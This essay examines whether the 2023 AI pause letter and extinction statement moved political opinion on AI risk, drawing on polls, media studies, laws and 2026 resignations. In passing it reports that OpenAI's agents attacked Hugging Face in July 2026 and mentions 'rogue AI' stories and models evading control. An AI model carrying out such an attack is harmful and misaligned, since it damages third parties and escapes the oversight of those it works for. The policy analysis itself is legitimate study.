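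Hickenlooper's letter may be better evidence than Sanders's bill that the window has moved. Sanders has spent decades proposing things that few colleagues would sign. Hickenlooper is a former businessman who also wants the United States to compete with China, and he presented AI safety to his party as a way to win the next presidential election. But he asked only that senators "consider" a ban. And Hickenlooper, Sanders and Cruz have faced little electoral risk for what they said, because none is up for re-election before 2030.

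Party institutions are moving in the same direction. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes automated AI research as a potential threat to the world, which is unusual language for a mainstream Democratic think tank. Cantwell has published a framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. News writers also take the danger seriously. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) opens by mentioning concern about "a future where AI evades human control altogether".

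Extinction risk will have to compete with other technology issues for the new majority's time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) also lists planned inquiries into Nvidia's chip sales, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's companies. Hickenlooper expects his party to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most legislation needs 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to support a bill, and Trump could still veto it.

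### What has become law

Laws have changed less than public discussion has, and most of the legal changes have come from outside the US federal government. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Its preamble lists unintended loss of control among those risks, in nearly the same words as the Bletchley Declaration.

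California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025. The new law requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's control, and to report critical incidents. New York passed a similar law that year. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share the safety tests of their most powerful models with the federal government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

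The leading House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could reduce the total amount of AI law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and its co-sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But it would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, so some safety advocates oppose it.

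### Where each policy stands

In the EU, duties to test models have reached "policy", the last step on Treviño's scale, which starts at "unthinkable". In Congress they are probably "sensible", since members of both parties sponsor bills to require testing, and the main disagreements are about who does it and whether states may go further.

Discussion of licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission before training or releasing a model, has changed little since 2023. Sam Altman suggested it to a Senate committee in May 2023, and Hawley and Blumenthal proposed it that September. At least some senators therefore already found it acceptable in 2023, but neither Congress nor the EU has adopted it. The power to block unsafe models discussed in the Senate talks was close to licensing, but it would let developers proceed without prior approval unless an official objected.

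A pause on AI training is still a radical proposal in the United States. Sanders and Casar support one, and the Speaker of the House explicitly rejects it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, but these tools would only make a pause possible, not impose one. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict data centres that summer, but they were responding to a different grievance.

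A ban on superintelligence has moved furthest given how drastic it is, from unthinkable to radical. In March 2023, people in the White House press room laughed at a call for an indefinite pause. Three and a half years later, a senator had announced a bill for a permanent ban. Hickenlooper's narrower ban on self-improving AI may be on the edge of acceptable. If other Democrats from competitive states take it up before the 2028 elections, that would be much stronger evidence of its acceptability than anything so far.

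Nationally, the window has widened but not shifted. Politicians can now propose federal testing, shutdown orders and perhaps limits on self-improvement, but they can also still oppose all new regulation, as the president and the Speaker do. For the window to shift, that opposition would have to become politically damaging. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina gave a faint sign of this among Republicans when he objected to the word "hoax", but he was retiring and still wanted industry to take the lead. Opposition to all new regulation may be losing acceptance faster among Democrats. Cantwell told the Senate in September that colleagues must stop "saying the industry can do what it wants", and by November a Democrat who wanted to lead the party in the Senate could hardly have disagreed with her.

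## Did the 2023 statements cause the change?

The strongest version of the claim is that politicians in 2026 would not be proposing to test, restrict or ban advanced AI if the pause letter and the extinction statement had never been published. It is plausible that the lists of signatories made private worry common knowledge, and that legislators eventually felt safe enough to write bills as a result.

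If the statements caused the change, public talk of extinction should have jumped in the weeks after 29 March and 30 May 2023. The first new speakers should have been experts who had kept quiet, followed by politicians who cited them. Those politicians should have asked for what the signatories wanted, above all a pause. Other events could have caused the change instead, but each would have left different evidence.

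| Explanation | When talk of extinction should rise | Who should start speaking | What they should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two statements | Weeks after 29 March and 30 May 2023 | Silent experts, then politicians who cite them | A pause, or "priority" for the risk |
| ChatGPT and later models | From December 2022, with a step at each big release | Journalists and ordinary users | Rules on fraud, cheating and jobs, with extinction as one worry among many |
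| Hinton's departure from Google | Early May 2023 | Other scientists, especially inside companies | No particular policy |
| The security incidents of 2026 | From July 2026 | Legislators who oversee security and technology | Testing, investigations, shutdown powers |
| The backlash against data centres | From about February 2026 | Residents, governors, local officials | Limits on construction, cheaper electricity |

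Several of these explanations can be partly true at once. The effect of Hinton's departure is almost impossible to separate from that of the extinction statement, because both came in the same month and his name heads the list of signatories.

### What came before the statements

The biggest rise in news coverage came too early for the extinction statement to explain it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI on 18 widely read English-language news sites, from six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to six months after. The abstract gives a tenfold rise in media attention, but the paper's monthly averages rise a little over sixfold, from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement came out. The pause letter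 is harder to rule out because it appeared four months into the second period, and a six-month average can't show how much of the rise came in the last two months.

Ryazanov and colleagues measured talk of danger with software that labels sentences by the kind of situation they describe, such as a warning or someone being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 percent before ChatGPT to 44.8 percent after. Multiplying these shares by the average number of articles per month gives about 50 such articles a month before and about 377 after. More than four-fifths of that increase would have happened even if the share had stayed the same, so readers in early 2023 saw more warnings about AI mainly because there was more news about it.

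Two of the researchers also read 400 of the danger sentences themselves. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase concerned fraud and abuse, although the share of vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled. Mentions of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9 percent of articles. This looks more like a reaction to a new product than to a warning about extinction, though an article can discuss extinction without mentioning artificial general intelligence. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have established causes. They also note that Google searches for AI surged immediately after ChatGPT's release, but people who searched for "AI" may only have wanted help with a task such as writing an essay.

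Swedish opinion pages followed a similar course. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the Swedish press from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Of these, 31 dealt mainly with short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, and 11 with long-term ones (hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence). The number of pieces began to climb in January 2023, before either statement. Coverage of short-term risks grew most, while coverage of long-term risks grew more modestly. On 18 February, more than five weeks before the pause letter, one article accused the leading AI companies of playing "Russian roulette" and called their work an existential risk.

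The Swedish articles also fit the causal claim poorly. If the statements had freed worried experts to speak, computer scientists should have been among the first, but the computer scientists and politicians in the sample wrote nothing on long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces, and four were by the same mathematician. Eleven articles from one country can't settle the question, but they show no sign that computer scientists who had kept quiet began to speak out.

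The subject was also gaining respectability before the extinction statement was released in late May. Four days earlier, Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) described concerns about existential risk as "becoming harder to ignore". Its evidence was Hinton's departure and a 2022 survey in which about half of the AI researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome above 10 percent.

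### Polls on either side

The best test of the extinction statement's effect on public worry is a poll that the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran twice, on 14 April and on 2–3 June 2023. Each time it asked more than 2,400 Americans how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. An estimated 71 percent of adults worried at most a little in April, and 68 percent in June. A randomly chosen June respondent would have been more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent means no change. Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement both came between the two polls, so neither his warning nor the statement seems to have had much immediate effect on public worry. But the question covered all of AI's negative effects, and people can come to believe in a distant catastrophe without thinking about it every day.

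YouGov's question about extinction itself shows no rise either. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, found 46 percent concerned. The figure was 43 percent on 20 November 2023, 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent again in June 2025, according to YouGov (2025). Because the first reading came five days after the pause letter's release, this series can't show the letter's effect.

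The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison for the pause letter comes from Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the issue. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who name AI when asked to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The question doesn't mention AI. The share was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent by the end of August 2026.

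The first rise, of 5 points, came over a period that included the pause letter, but also GPT-4 and most of ChatGPT's first winter. The next rise, of 3 points, came over the period of Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, but with only 300 respondents it could be chance. Most of the growth came later. Nine points came before 2026, too early to be explained by that year's security incidents or the turn against data centres, and another ten came before Coxon's resignation. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of "rogue AI" stories explain the recent growth, but it did not test this.

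Other poll series have readings too far apart to help settle whether the statements caused the change. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), the share of Britons who chose AI as a likely cause of extinction rose from 7 percent in February 2022 to 17 percent about 15 months later. According to AI Impacts, the share of Americans in Pew's polls who were more concerned than excited about AI was already 37 percent in 2021, and it jumped between December 2022 and August 2023. Both gaps include all five of the months in 2023 that matter.

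The polls are evidence against the idea that the extinction statement frightened the public. They are much weaker evidence against the common-knowledge mechanism, in which people say more without believing anything new. The title of 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (May 2023) suggests that even campaigners had underestimated how many people were worried. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (early June 2023), 55 percent agreed with the extinction statement and 56 percent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, though hardly any politicians were proposing a pause. In Overton's theory politicians follow the public, but here they avoided a policy that most of the public already accepted, probably because few voters cared enough to reward or punish them over it.

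### Three resignations

Resignations from AI companies suggest that circumstances can matter more than the message. Leike's post in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Coxon's drew over 100 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril" in a post that drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Lichtenberg notes that more senior people had issued much the same warning before Coxon, so neither the argument nor the speaker's standing can easily explain the difference.

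Sharma is the better comparison, because the two worked for the same company and resigned seven months apart. Lichtenberg's explanation is the backlash against data centres. Three polling and tracking organisations date the turn in public opinion to February and March 2026, when Sharma's post was already out or just appearing. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not good, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst of them.

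However, OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July. Both circumstances changed between the two resignations, so view counts can't separate their effects. Politicians' responses are more informative. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and planned an investigation. People familiar with the Senate's AI safety talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the talks. Neither response concerned electricity bills. The backlash may explain why people were willing to listen, but the incidents and the resignation explain the policies better.

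The three messages were also less alike than Lichtenberg suggests. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is a criticism of management, whereas Coxon accused two companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's colleagues then publicly vouched for the account, and one called it "broadly accurate". A more vivid accusation, backed by colleagues, would probably have spread further in any year.

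View counts are a poor measure of influence. Lichtenberg writes of "over 100 million accounts", but one account can view a post many times. A view may also come from someone who scrolled past the post or thought it ridiculous. The figures cover different lengths of time, and a platform that promotes popular posts can turn a small early lead into a very large one.

### Popular and true

Once a warning is spreading, people can come to believe it because it is popular, even without evidence. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they hear it often, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often too.

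A related model, the information cascade, shows how this can happen even among sensible people. Suppose people announce one after another whether they think a warning is right, and each has a private clue that is correct two times in three. The first two people's clues support the warning, and they say so. The third has a clue against it, but two clues outweigh one, so she agrees with them. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so the thousandth endorsement adds nothing to the evidence in the first two clues. Both of those clues are wrong one time in nine, and then everyone confidently agrees on the wrong answer.

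The size of a cascade therefore isn't evidence of whether AI threatens extinction. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so showing that a belief spread this way doesn't refute it. The same process could have sustained the ridicule of early 2023, if people laughed because others did. The model doesn't fit the public's first reaction to the extinction statement, since a cascade of belief should have raised the poll numbers, but it may fit September 2026 better.

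### The case for the statements

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, which calls for a halt, thinks people overlook how far the window has moved because they forget where it used to be. She says people remember being slightly ahead of their time but judge this by today's standards, so they suppose they always held today's views. Her main example is gay marriage, which she remembers almost no adult around her supporting in 2000. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls AI safety experts in Berkeley telling her three years earlier that a pause was all but impossible and that existential risk was too "weird" for a mass movement. By 2026 Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, was calling extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority".

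This is a good reason to distrust people who now say that the subject was always respectable. But an organiser may also remember more resistance than there was, and contemporary records such as the White House transcripts are more reliable than anyone's memory. Elmore's argument also addresses how far the window moved rather than what moved it. She gives more useful evidence that the statements had an effect when she mentions that she asked the experts about a pause "precisely because" the idea had polled so well after the pause letter. In her case at least, the letter led to a poll question, and the answers encouraged a campaign that was still running in 2026.

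A survey at Harvard offers some evidence that hearing the arguments can change minds. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk there on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after. On average, they put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded, at 50.5 percent before the event and 56.9 percent after it. A third raised their estimate, 7 percent lowered it and the rest didn't change it.

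People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Agreement with the extinction statement, which Kestin and Soares used word for word, rose from 93 to 96 percent.

The respondents differed from ordinary voters: they had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. There was no comparison group, the second survey came straight after the event, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. The survey also tested the effect of an hour of argument, whereas the extinction statement contains no argument. The statement could have changed minds in this way only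 by making people willing to attend such a talk.

### Caused, sped up, or supplied the words for

The statements caused the change if it would not have happened without them. They sped it up if it would have happened later anyway, and they affected its wording if it would have happened at about the same time but in different language.

The evidence that the 2023 statements caused the change is strongest for wording. Soon after the extinction statement came out, Rishi Sunak acknowledged reports that AI posed "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", as YouGov noted. His comparison plainly came from the Center for AI Safety, but the Center had deliberately avoided the vaguer phrase "existential risk" because readers could interpret it in different ways, according to an article excerpted by The Living Library. In 2026 Bernie Sanders wanted a pause, an idea the signatories had made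 familiar, and planned a briefing for fellow lawmakers with Hinton and Max Tegmark, as LaCasse reports. But Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face as the reason for acting.

It is harder to judge whether the statements sped up the change. Leaders quoted the extinction statement within months, but by early 2025 the American and British governments had turned away from the language of safety. An early gain could have lasted until 2026 only through something that survived that reversal, such as campaign groups or speakers whom legislators already knew to call. Elmore's group and Sanders's guest list are examples, although Sanders would probably have invited Hinton even without the statements.

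The evidence that the statements caused the change outright is weak. Coverage grew before the extinction statement, public awareness grew mostly long after it, and the boldest bills followed events that no signatory arranged. Still, nobody can observe how 2026 would have looked without the statements, and small early causes are easy to miss.

Warnings may also have pushed in the opposite direction. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, suggest that people can shorten "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They did not measure how often this happens, but they give a famous example. Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spent years warning against building such systems, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.
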